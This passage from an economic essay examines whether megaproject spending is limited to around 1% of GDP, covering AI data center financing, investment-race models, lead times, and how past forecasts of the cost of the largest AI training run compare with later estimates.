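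Imports reduce the burden on the American economy. Furman assumes that about three-quarters of the above-trend investment is imported, mainly as computers, and estimates that the data center boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. In its reliance on imports, the United States is closer to Panama during the canal expansion than to itself during Apollo. The boom still seems to have displaced a little other investment through higher interest rates. Private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though rates may have risen for other reasons too.

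### How borrowing fills the gap

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for data centers from operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' capital expenditure was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 2026 to be the first full year in which capital expenditure exceeds cash flow.

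Morgan Stanley estimates that the hyperscalers' additional computing will cost about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that more than half of this will come from outside investors. About 40% of the total would be debt. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank or the bond market, would provide about $800 billion, compared with about $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds.

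Meta's Hyperion data center is an example. It has a planned capacity of about 2 gigawatts and costs around $30 billion, which at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices would pay for the buildings and power but few of the chips. Meta sold 80% of the project to outside investors. Brown reports that the project's debt carries an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid if it had borrowed directly, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the deal. In return, Meta keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet.

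Companies have started to finance chips in a similar way. In October 2026 several banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company would buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Yicai. Broadcom backs part of the debt by promising to cover some of the loss if the chips fall in value. Lenders need such a promise because chips become outdated much sooner than railway track.

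This borrowing became harder in the autumn. Yields on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reached about 16% in mid-October. OpenAI cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. On October 30, the credit rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative and predicted that Meta's spending would exceed its operating cash flow by $71 billion in 2027. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, and Reuters named financing and doubtful returns on AI spending among investors' worries.

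These events show that the boom depends on investors' confidence, but not yet that it has reached a limit. Lenders who demand a 16% yield from a company like CoreWeave are close to refusing to lend, but OpenAI was still seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering two weeks after the November fall, according to the Associated Press. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published before the autumn, concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That still seems right for the strongest companies, but weaker ones may already have to build less. The cloud company Nscale signed a contract to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing, but disclosed in its September filing that it had no binding commitments for the money it needed to fulfil the contract.

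If a lack of financing stops the boom, the point at which it stops will probably depend on how much revenue investors expect. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, says the boom will last only if AI companies meet high expectations for earnings. Investors could rationally finance investment worth more than 3% of GDP if they expected annual revenue of $3.7 trillion, but might refuse to finance even 1% if they didn't.

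### Whether a boom bears on a ceiling for single projects

Booms differ from single projects in ways that justify treating them separately. Each railway company chose its own lines, and none had to decide whether the United States should put 6% of its income into railways. When a company failed, its investors took the loss while others kept building, and a new owner could often buy the track cheaply and run trains on it. The federal government alone paid for Apollo, and a half-finished Moon program would have been of little use to anyone else.

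Companies in a boom can also sell their output as they build, so lenders can look at the earnings from one data center before they pay for the next. The builders of a single large project have to commit much more before they know whether it works. Investors might therefore put 3% of GDP into thousands of data centers even if nobody would put 1% into one machine. The economic theory of investment races gives further reasons why rivals might together spend more than any one of them would alone.

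But the AI boom is unusually concentrated. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that five companies account for the vast majority of AI infrastructure spending. Meta alone expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. That is between 0.4% and 0.45% of American GDP, so one company's management is committing about the same share of national income as Congress did for Apollo in its most expensive year. Meta's spending is more like NASA's whole budget than like Apollo, though, because it covers many sites and partly supports the company's social networks.

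The companies also depend on one another, so their risks are less separate than they look. Of the money invested in American AI companies from 2021 to 2025, 55% came from other companies in the AI supply chain, according to Bank for International Settlements research cited by Yicai. A chipmaker may invest in a cloud company that buys its chips, and the cloud company may borrow against a contract with an AI developer in which the chipmaker also owns a stake. Investors may also hold shares, infrastructure funds and private loans that are legally separate but all exposed to future demand for AI, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. If that demand falls short, these investments could all lose money at once, much as they would in a single failed project.

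Shared risk still doesn't make the boom a single project, because no authority can direct or cancel all of it and the companies are competing for the same customers.

Whether a boom is evidence against a ceiling depends on the ceiling's supposed cause. The railway and AI booms both show that large economies can spare more than 1% of their output for one technology, although imports weaken the AI example. A boom is much weaker evidence against a limit on how much a single payer will risk on a single goal, because each company risks only its own part. Outside financing blurs this distinction somewhat, because it lets a company start a project that it would be unwilling to pay for alone. Hyperion, for example, has one site and one main user, but many investors share its cost. ITER's members also shared the cost of their project, using public money.

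The largest sites are small next to the boom as a whole. A campus of Hyperion's size would cost about $82 billion, including chips, at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. If its owners spent that in a single year, the spending would equal 0.25% of American GDP, well below Apollo's peak. To match Apollo, companies would have to build and equip more than 3 gigawatts of capacity at one site within a year.

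## Why spending on one project might be limited

Past projects and booms stopped at very different shares of GDP, so a common percentage limit probably didn't stop them. Four other explanations are worth testing, and they lead to different predictions about the next large project.

| Explanation | What sets the limit | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Other programs competing for the same public money | Projects stop at a share of the budget that pays for them |
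| Threat | How much leaders fear a rival, and whether they have a clear goal | Spending jumps after a shock and falls when the danger passes |
| Physical capacity | Workers, materials and construction time | Extra money buys little extra speed, but slower projects can still become very large |
| Expected returns | What investors think they will earn | Spending follows forecasts of revenue, with no fixed share |

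Only the fixed-budget explanation would produce anything like a stable percentage, and that would be a share of public spending rather than of GDP.

### A fixed government budget

A government that starts a very expensive project has to take money from other programs, raise taxes or borrow more, as James Lewis points out in *Moonshots Are Expensive*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS. If higher taxes and debt are politically impossible, the project competes with everything else the government pays for. The Super Collider fits this explanation well, since its cost was negligible relative to the economy but large relative to the capped science budgets that the Congressional Budget Office studied in 1991.

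A constant limit on a project's share of federal outlays fits the Manhattan Project and Apollo badly. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.9% of outlays and Apollo at 2.7%. If the limit had been 2.7% in both periods, the Manhattan Project could have spent $2.5 billion in fiscal year 1945, or 1.1% of GDP. Such a limit would therefore vary a lot as a share of GDP, depending on the size of the government.

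Budgets can also grow. Lewis argues that successful wars and moonshots always increase debt, and that the United States can safely borrow for them. Apollo's spending grew tenfold in three years because Congress expanded the space budget, not because it shut down other programs on that scale. Competition within a budget seems to better explain why ordinary large projects get cancelled than what limits spending on exceptional ones.

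### Fear and a clear goal

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal and responded to a threat from a rival. The Congressional Research Service compared them with federal energy research, which also responded to a threat, the oil crises of the 1970s. President Jimmy Carter called that response the "moral equivalent of war". But energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including a wider range of energy sources, commercial success and environmental protection.

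From 1975 to 1980, federal energy research averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average. The threat brought in money on Apollo's scale, but the lack of a single goal kept that money from going into a single project. This suggests that fear affects how much a government spends, and that a clear goal helps concentrate the money enough to set a record.

Testing whether fear of a threat drives spending requires a measure of the threat that doesn't depend on the spending. Otherwise, anyone can explain a budget afterwards by saying that leaders were or weren't frightened enough. For energy, the oil price is a reasonable measure, and the evidence is mixed. Research funding rose with oil prices in the 1970s and fell with them in the 1980s, but it did not rise in the same way when prices climbed between 2004 and 2008.

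The threat explanation also implies no upper limit on spending. A government that feared losing a technological race as much as the United States feared losing the Second World War could spend far more than 0.4% of GDP on one project, if the project could use the money.

### Workers, materials and time

Physical shortages can prevent a project from spending money it already has, as happened when the Manhattan Project ran short of construction workers. These shortages mainly limit how fast a project can spend. A country can train more electricians and build more factories, so a project that would be impossible in two years may be feasible in ten.

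The limit is then the supply of particular inputs, which can be scarce even in a huge economy. For AI, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, names electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment as growing bottlenecks in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. In a Carnegie Endowment financial model of data centers, the time a site takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives.

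The leading AI developers have partly avoided these limits by taking a larger share of the world's computing. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more on total production once they hold most of that computing. Worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would require dramatic economic changes.

A physical limit, such as a shortage of chips or grid connections, can make a project smaller but more expensive, because buyers bid up the prices of what is scarce. The BIS also warns that companies may sign long contracts to secure future supply, which could increase overinvestment.

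### Returns that no longer cover the cost

A private investor has a simpler reason to stop, which is that the project isn't expected to pay. The condition for investing is:

p × V / (1 + r)^T > C

Here p is the probability of success, V is the value the investor would capture, r is the annual return the investor requires, T is the delay in years and C is the cost. Dividing by (1 + r)^T discounts the future value, because money that arrives later is worth less now. The condition also applies to each expansion of a project, so another $10 billion is worth spending only if it adds more than $10 billion of expected discounted value.

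GDP doesn't appear in the formula. A larger economy may offer a larger market and so raise V, but nothing in the formula makes investors stop at 1% of GDP. The formula can also include the other explanations. Fear of a rival raises the value a government places on success, and physical shortages raise the cost and the delay.

Small changes in expectations can have very large effects. Suppose a company can build a $20 billion system with an expected discounted value of $50 billion, for an expected gain of $30 billion. Or it can build a $200 billion system that might be worth $1 trillion in three years. At a required return of 15% a year, that $1 trillion is worth about $658 billion today.

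| Chance that the larger system succeeds | Its expected value today | Expected gain after its $200 billion cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $197 billion | –$3 billion | Spend $20 billion |
| 36% | $237 billion | $37 billion | Spend $200 billion |

Expected value rises by only a fifth, but justified spending rises tenfold. A delay can reverse the decision just as easily. If the larger system took four years instead of three, its expected gain at a 36% chance of success would fall to $6 billion, and the company would do better with the smaller system.

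The jump is so large because the company has only two choices. If it could build a system of any size, its response would depend on how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines. Wachter and Wachter assume a steep decline, with twice as much AI capital producing only 26% more output. In their model, a 50% chance of another big jump in productivity raises justified capital from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, far less than a tenfold increase. For a tenfold increase, the output expected from any given amount of capital would have to rise to about 4.6 times its original level. If doubling capital raised output by 87%, that expected output would have to rise by only 26%.

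Which case is more realistic depends on the project. Apollo was close to an all-or-nothing choice. Data centers can earn money at many sizes, so spending on them should respond more gradually.

For equipment that brings in revenue every year, the same condition applies to annual income. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), AI revenue has to cover a year's share of the equipment's cost, the cost of running it and a return on the capital. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions of a four-year life and a 15% return, a $200 billion cluster would need $80 billion a year before paying for power or staff. If the chips stayed useful for six years, it would need about $63 billion a year.

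The formula leaves out what happens to the investor if the project fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an early 2026 interview that companies have to reserve data centers one to two years ahead (Fortune, 2026). He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, it would go bankrupt should growth slow to fivefold or arrive a year late. A company may therefore reject a project with a positive expected return because it could not survive the project's failure, whereas the US government would have survived the failure of Apollo.

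### Longer lead times and smaller steps

The larger an investment in computing is, the longer investors have to wait before they learn whether it pays. Epoch AI bases an argument about future growth on this delay, which it estimates as follows:

| Investment in computing | What takes the time | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
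| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years, or roughly a year for each.

In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. If each tenfold increase in the amount adds a year to the lead time, each 2.2-fold increase adds about four months, so each step takes four months longer than the one before. Over five steps, the delays of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months add up to five years.

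Epoch AI's argument about a trillion-dollar cluster applies to all the computing one company has, not to a single machine. A company could still increase its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using more of its computing for training.

Uncertain returns, like lead times, may limit spending on a single project. In GATE, an economic model of AI, the optimal investment today is $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024. Epoch AI expects investors to expand computing in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns before each step.

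In the earlier example, the $200 billion system isn't worth building outright at a 30% chance of success. But suppose a $20 billion trial could show within two years whether the system would work. Seven times out of ten, the company would stop after losing $20 billion. Otherwise, it would build the full system knowing that it would succeed. Even with the extra delay, the expected gain is about $84 billion. Real trials are less informative, but they can still make a huge project worth attempting in stages when nobody would pay for it all at once.

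Lead times can also be shorter than those in the table. xAI, another AI developer, finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. Projects of that size normally take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have all the money, and better tests might show the value of an AI system before customers use it. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months. In that case, the trillion-dollar date would slip by less than two years.

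Spending shows no sign of slowing so far. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected. Extending the same trend gives over $1 trillion in 2027. These figures are a weak test of the lead-time argument, because hyperscalers spread their money over many sites and customers. Building many sites in parallel avoids some of the delay, so lead times probably limit a single giant site more than a company's total computing.

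### Races between companies

Waiting for results is harder when a rival might get ahead in the meantime. Economists study this problem with models of contests, in which each competitor pays for a chance at a prize. In a simple version, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. With n equal companies and a prize worth V, each company does best by spending:

V × (n – 1) / n²

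If the prize is worth $500 billion, two rivals will spend $125 billion each, and five will spend $80 billion each. Each of the five still expects to gain, because a one-in-five chance of the prize is worth $100 billion, but together they spend $400 billion to win $500 billion. If all five cut their spending by 90%, they would save $360 billion and their chances would be the same, but each would then have a strong reason to spend more than the others.

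Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, uses contest theory to model the AI boom as a competition between companies for a few dominant positions. The companies can commit money early through debt and stakes in one another. With figures from company accounts and published deals, the model gives total investment of about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, so that lower prices attract fewer extra customers. Larger booms in the model end in deeper busts, and committing early makes a bust more likely.

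The BIS used this model in its annual report to estimate the AI sector's total payoff after costs. The payoff shrinks as companies spend more, and it can turn negative if AI proves much less productive than expected. So a race can push an industry's spending past what its combined returns justify, even if each company's bet is reasonable.

Competition's effect on the largest single project is less clear. In the simple contest, a company spends much more when it faces one rival than when it faces none, but each additional rival reduces what each company spends, even though total spending rises. Going from two competitors to five cuts each company's spending by about a third. A race might therefore produce several large projects instead of one record-breaking one.

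Rivalry probably doesn't explain all the spending on AI. Wachter and Wachter calculated what would justify the investment of the five largest hyperscalers through 2027 if each ignored its competitors and expected to be the only survivor. Amazon would still have to believe that AI productivity had risen at least twofold, and Oracle about sixfold. Managers' caution or a wish to protect a monopoly can reduce investment. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) gives a further reason to expect too much investment: rewards may rise very steeply for the most capable AI models. Companies would then overspend just to stay ahead, much as students may overinvest in education to outrank one another.

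### What takes the place of GDP for a company

Of the factors that affect government spending, expected returns and physical capacity apply most directly to companies. Shortages may affect companies more, because a wartime government can order suppliers to serve its project first, while a company has to outbid other buyers. Fear also affects companies, but in a milder form, as the fear of losing customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes some cloud computing spending as defensive for this reason, but warns that such spending can still destroy value.

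A company can't tax anyone, so national income is a poor guide to how much it can spend on one project. Alphabet, for example, planned to spend about $185 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is only about 0.6% of American GDP but more than the company's 2025 cash flow of $165 billion.

A company's closest equivalent to national income is its operating cash flow, because it can spend that money without raising more from lenders or new shareholders, but this isn't a firm ceiling. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing about three times as fast as their cash flow, though Epoch AI notes that all five remain profitable. A company pays for a data center up front, but the cost reduces its profits gradually over the data center's useful life.

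A young company can borrow far more than its annual revenue, especially with a supplier's backing. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the buildout, more than five times that revenue. Lenders were relying on Anthropic's future payments and on backing from larger companies. Broadcom, a supplier, backed $30 billion of a $34.5 billion loan package for chips, and most of the backed debt paid 5.75% interest. Lenders without this protection, who would also be repaid last, required 8.5%.

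A company's market value also affects how much it can spend, because it can raise money by selling new shares. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder. Market value reflects profits expected many years ahead, so it can support spending far above current cash flow. It can also fall quickly when investors lose confidence, just as the company needs more money. Shareholders and lenders don't always agree on a company's prospects. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* warned that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets.

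A company can combine these sources. One that had $150 billion of annual cash flow, borrowed another $150 billion and sold new shares worth 3% of its $3 trillion market value could spend $390 billion in one year, or about 1.2% of American GDP. It would struggle to do so every year, because its debts would mount and lenders would eventually want to see the revenue.

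## Forecasts that assumed a limit of 1% of GDP

In 2018 the most expensive AI experiment had cost about $10 million, far below the limit of 1% of GDP. Forecasters used the limit mainly to estimate how long costs could keep growing. Several of the dates they gave have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what developers spent.

### Carey's five to six years

Carey started from an OpenAI estimate that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold in just under a year. Because the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising a little more slowly, tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The starting point was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, which cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments.

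The time left before costs reach a limit is then:

Years left = years per tenfold increase × log₁₀(limit / starting cost)

For a limit of $200 billion, the ratio is 20,000 and its logarithm is 4.3. Multiplying the logarithm by the unrounded growth times (1.129 and 1.391 years) gives 4.9 to 6.0 years, so the trend had to end between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Carey also set a lower limit of $20 billion for private companies, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years, by early 2023 at the latest.

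Carey's calculation contains a small error. Computation that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold every 0.97 years, but Carey then treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correct rate, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach $200 billion in 4.5 to 5.5 years.

Carey correctly concluded that growth had to slow down soon, and this conclusion barely depends on the 1% figure. The trend was so fast that a limit of 2% of GDP would have extended it by only four or five months. Even if the United States had been willing to spend its entire GDP on one experiment, the trend could have lasted less than three years longer. Carey also called the dates upper bounds, since the trend might stop sooner.

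Carey's trend stopped much sooner. It had the largest experiment costing $40 million by the spring of 2019. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost that much, and it came out in March 2023. It was still the most expensive publicly announced training run in May 2024, when the trend would have been close to $200 billion, thousands of times as much. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Carey's starting figure of $10 million includes preliminary experiments and the GPT-4 estimate doesn't. But including experiments would have to raise GPT-4's cost several hundredfold for it to reach even the private limit.

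*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), written for a research center at Georgetown University, extended nearly the same trend. If computing prices stayed constant, the cost of the largest training run would pass Apollo's annual spending in October 2024 and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. If prices halved every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. The paper concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had.

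Their benchmark for Apollo was 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion a year. They apparently mistook Apollo's share of federal outlays, which the Congressional Research Service put at 2.2%, for its share of GDP. At the correct 0.4% of GDP, the benchmark would have been about $80 billion and the trend would have passed it in early 2024, so the fivefold error moved the date by only about eight months.

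### Cotra's cap on spending

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the 1% limit part of a much more detailed model in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth enormously. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then asked when somebody could afford it. The amount of computation that a developer can afford is:

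Affordable computation = spending on one training run × operations per dollar

Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double about every two years. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and once spending was near that cap, it would grow only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year. Cotra also assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years.

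With a hard cut-off, spending would reach the cap in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion. Cotra's curve flattens gradually instead, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that GDP growth becomes the main driver of spending growth in her curve around 2035.

Cotra explained the cap only briefly, saying she was "anchoring to the costs of major technological megaprojects" in a passage quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years and Apollo at about 3.6% over its four peak years. Both figures are cumulative, and both look too high. The Manhattan Project's total cost comes to 1.7% only when divided by the much smaller GDP of 1941, and Apollo's four most expensive years add up to about 1.8%. Even on Cotra's figures, the annual averages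 are 0.34% and 0.9%, so the 1% cap is a rounded guess slightly above the higher average.

Cotra reasoned more carefully about companies, using their cash and market value instead of GDP. In 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and she thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project this promising, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. A whole project might therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. She expected a project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, with the rest spent on salaries, data and smaller experiments, which left about $100 billion for the run.

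Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 implies a doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two and Hadshar lists as 2.5. By 2040, $100 billion would be under 0.3% of US GDP. So for the first fifteen years, the forecast of company spending depended much more on Cotra's view of corporate finance than on the comparison with Apollo.

### How much depends on the cap

A rough calculation shows what a different cap would have done to Cotra's results. Once spending has reached the cap, affordable computation still grows relative to the amount required, because GDP grows, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. In doublings per year, these contribute about 0.04, 0.40 and 0.29 to 0.50, for a total of 0.73 to 0.94. If the cap is multiplied by k, any milestone that comes well after spending reaches it moves forward by:

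Years gained = log₂(k) / doublings per year

Doubling the cap to 2% of GDP brings such a milestone forward by 1.1 to 1.4 years. Cutting it to 0.4%, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached in their peak years, delays the milestone by 1.4 to 1.8 years. Milestones that come before spending nears the cap hardly move. These changes are small for a model whose central estimate was 2050.

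People who read Cotra's draft questioned the cap. One objection was that the developers would probably be multinational companies, whose fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. A cap based on world GDP would be about four times as high, which would let spending double twice more before it levelled off. Cotra had considered using world GDP, but found that she then wanted to lower the percentage, because people coordinate less well across the world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP because it offered more historical comparisons. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses world GDP with a much lower percentage. Its high-spending scenario stops at $100 billion, which is 0.1% of world GDP and about 0.4% of American GDP.

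Cotra herself suggested a better limit, based on profit. A forecaster could estimate the value a transformative system would create, the share its developer would capture and the size of the leading company, then calculate how much it would be rational to invest. This is essentially the investment condition from the previous section. Cotra expected companies to spend less than the rational amount, because they might be unable to raise all the capital that such a profitable project would justify. Her critic thought they could also spend more, if owners paid for AI out of curiosity or altruism. Nobody seems to have built the profit-based limit into the model, probably because all three inputs are very hard to estimate.

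### The superforecasters' $35 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. About 31 of them answered a question on the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024, and their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost would double every 8.4 years.

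At that rate the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050, and spending would not reach 1% of American GDP until late in the next century, so the cap has no effect on such a forecast. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model and left the cap at 1%, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the largest reason for the delay.

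The superforecasters mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They argued that the most expensive training runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of training text would keep language models small. Those who gave higher forecasts followed Cotra and expected costs to grow towards company budgets and the shares of GDP spent on past megaprojects.

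One team used Carey's calculation as a reason to forecast low costs. It pointed out that the 2018 trend implied a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024, more than even the largest companies' total budgets, and so could not last. This was true but didn't help much in forecasting the cost in 2024, because a trend that can't reach $200 billion might stop at $3 billion just as easily as at $35 million.

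OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the largest run had probably passed the forecast for 2024 by the time the tournament ended. Few participants could have known this, since OpenAI didn't release the model until March 2023. Cotra had allowed for such secrecy in 2020, when she guessed that the largest unreleased model had already used two to eight times as much computation as the largest published one she considered.

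### Epoch AI's extrapolation to $233 billion

In January 2023, Epoch AI estimated the cost of 124 AI systems published since 2009 and asked when the largest run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. It took this threshold from Cotra and was "highly uncertain about the true limits to spending". The most expensive system in the data was Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022, at $3.27 million. The gap between that and $233 billion is 4.86 tenfold increases. Across all the systems, costs had risen by 0.49 of a tenfold increase per year, or about threefold:

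2022.5 + 4.86 / 0.49 ≈ 2032

Costs for the largest systems had grown more slowly, by about 60% (0.2 orders of magnitude) per year. At that rate, they would reach 1% of GDP in 2047. The best guess used the slower rate and a higher starting cost of $380 million in 2025, which gave 2040, with a 90% confidence interval of 2033 to 2062.

The 1% threshold also affected this forecast's growth rate. The author first averaged the two historical rates to get 0.39, which would bring costs to about $200 billion by 2035. The author thought this was less than 50% likely, partly because Alphabet's entire revenue in 2021 was only $258 billion, and reduced the rate to 0.3. The author then cut it to 0.2 in deference to Cotra, whose own growth rate depended on what she thought companies could afford by 2040. So the forecast doesn't independently confirm that spending will take until 2040 to reach 1% of GDP,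 because doubts that anyone would spend that much were part of the reason for choosing such slow growth.

### What Apollo-scale spending would buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the US government could carry out if it spent the same share of GDP as past megaprojects, rather than when costs would reach a limit. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% comes to about $122 billion a year, and the 0.8% that NASA received during Apollo comes to $244 billion. They concluded that a national project could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

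Their calculation for the higher budget covers three years of spending, with 80% of the money going on hardware. Each year's chips perform 30% more operations per dollar than the last:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $780 billion of hardware at 2025 prices

Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second. If the run lasts 100 days, the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles that speed, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much. The headline figure is higher because Berg and Ho made a second estimate. It assumes the government takes over the computing that American companies already own and most of what Nvidia is expected to sell them. Together these would equal 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, and Berg and Ho estimate that they could support a run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

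A single site with all this hardware would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. American companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of that to the project under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. The generators themselves might cost only $8 billion.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for about 18 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice their estimate. A project of that size would need twice the planned gas capacity, so power could delay it more than Berg and Ho expected. They acknowledge other problems, including a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, and the time needed to test each increase in scale before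 attempting the next. Such a large order would also raise chip prices, although a government might be able to make manufacturers sell closer to cost.

Berg and Ho treat 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP as a precedent for what a government might spend, and never suggest that it couldn't spend more. Cotra's cap also applies only to the cost of the computation in one run, while Berg and Ho's budget covers the whole stock of chips, which would still be useful after the run ended.

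The forecast date is still a year away, and the government has not started a project of this kind. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 is more than three times the higher budget, so the money has turned out to be available, though it is spread over many sites and uses.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The best recent figure for the largest training run comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. With GPT-4 at $40 million, that implies about $400 million. If the record had doubled every year to reach that level, it would have been about $140 million at the start of 2025. But the record rises in jumps, so the 2025 figure is rougher than the 2026 one.

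| Forecast of the largest run's cost | Start of 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Superforecasters (2022) | $35 million | $40 million |
| Epoch AI, simple trend (2023) | $60 million | $310 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess (2023) | $380 million | $770 million |
| Estimated outcome | About $140 million | About $400 million |

The figures for July 2026 extend each forecast at its own growth rate.

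Cotra's starting cost was about seven times too high, and the superforecasters' was four times too low. By July 2026 Cotra was about four times too high and the superforecasters were ten times too low, because costs had been doubling every year, while Cotra had assumed every two years and the superforecasters every eight. The largest run already costs more than the superforecasters' median implied for 2050. Cotra's short-run forecasts were also too high. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she said that a $1 billion run by 2025 had become less likely.

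These scores cover only models that outsiders know about. If a developer has secretly trained a model several times as expensive, Cotra's forecast was better than it looks and the superforecasters' was even worse.

Epoch AI's simple trend comes closest for 2026, but partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. It started too low, from Minerva, although GPT-4 was trained in the same year and cost about twelve times as much, and it assumed growth that was too fast. Since GPT-4, the cost of the largest run has roughly doubled each year (about 0.3 orders of magnitude), the rate that Epoch AI's author had settled on before deferring to Cotra. If that growth continued, the largest run would cost $233 billion in about 2036.

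Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of Cotra's model, calls her "pretty close" on willingness to spend. That seems fair for the size of the data center boom but generous for the growth in spending on single runs after 2025. She forecast a doubling every two years, or 41% a year, and the record has been growing by about 100% a year. The review is right that her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was closer to 200%. A later version of the model gives 2030 instead of the 2040s because it corrects that and the other growth rates, not because of any change to the cap.

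### Growth slowed far below 1% of GDP

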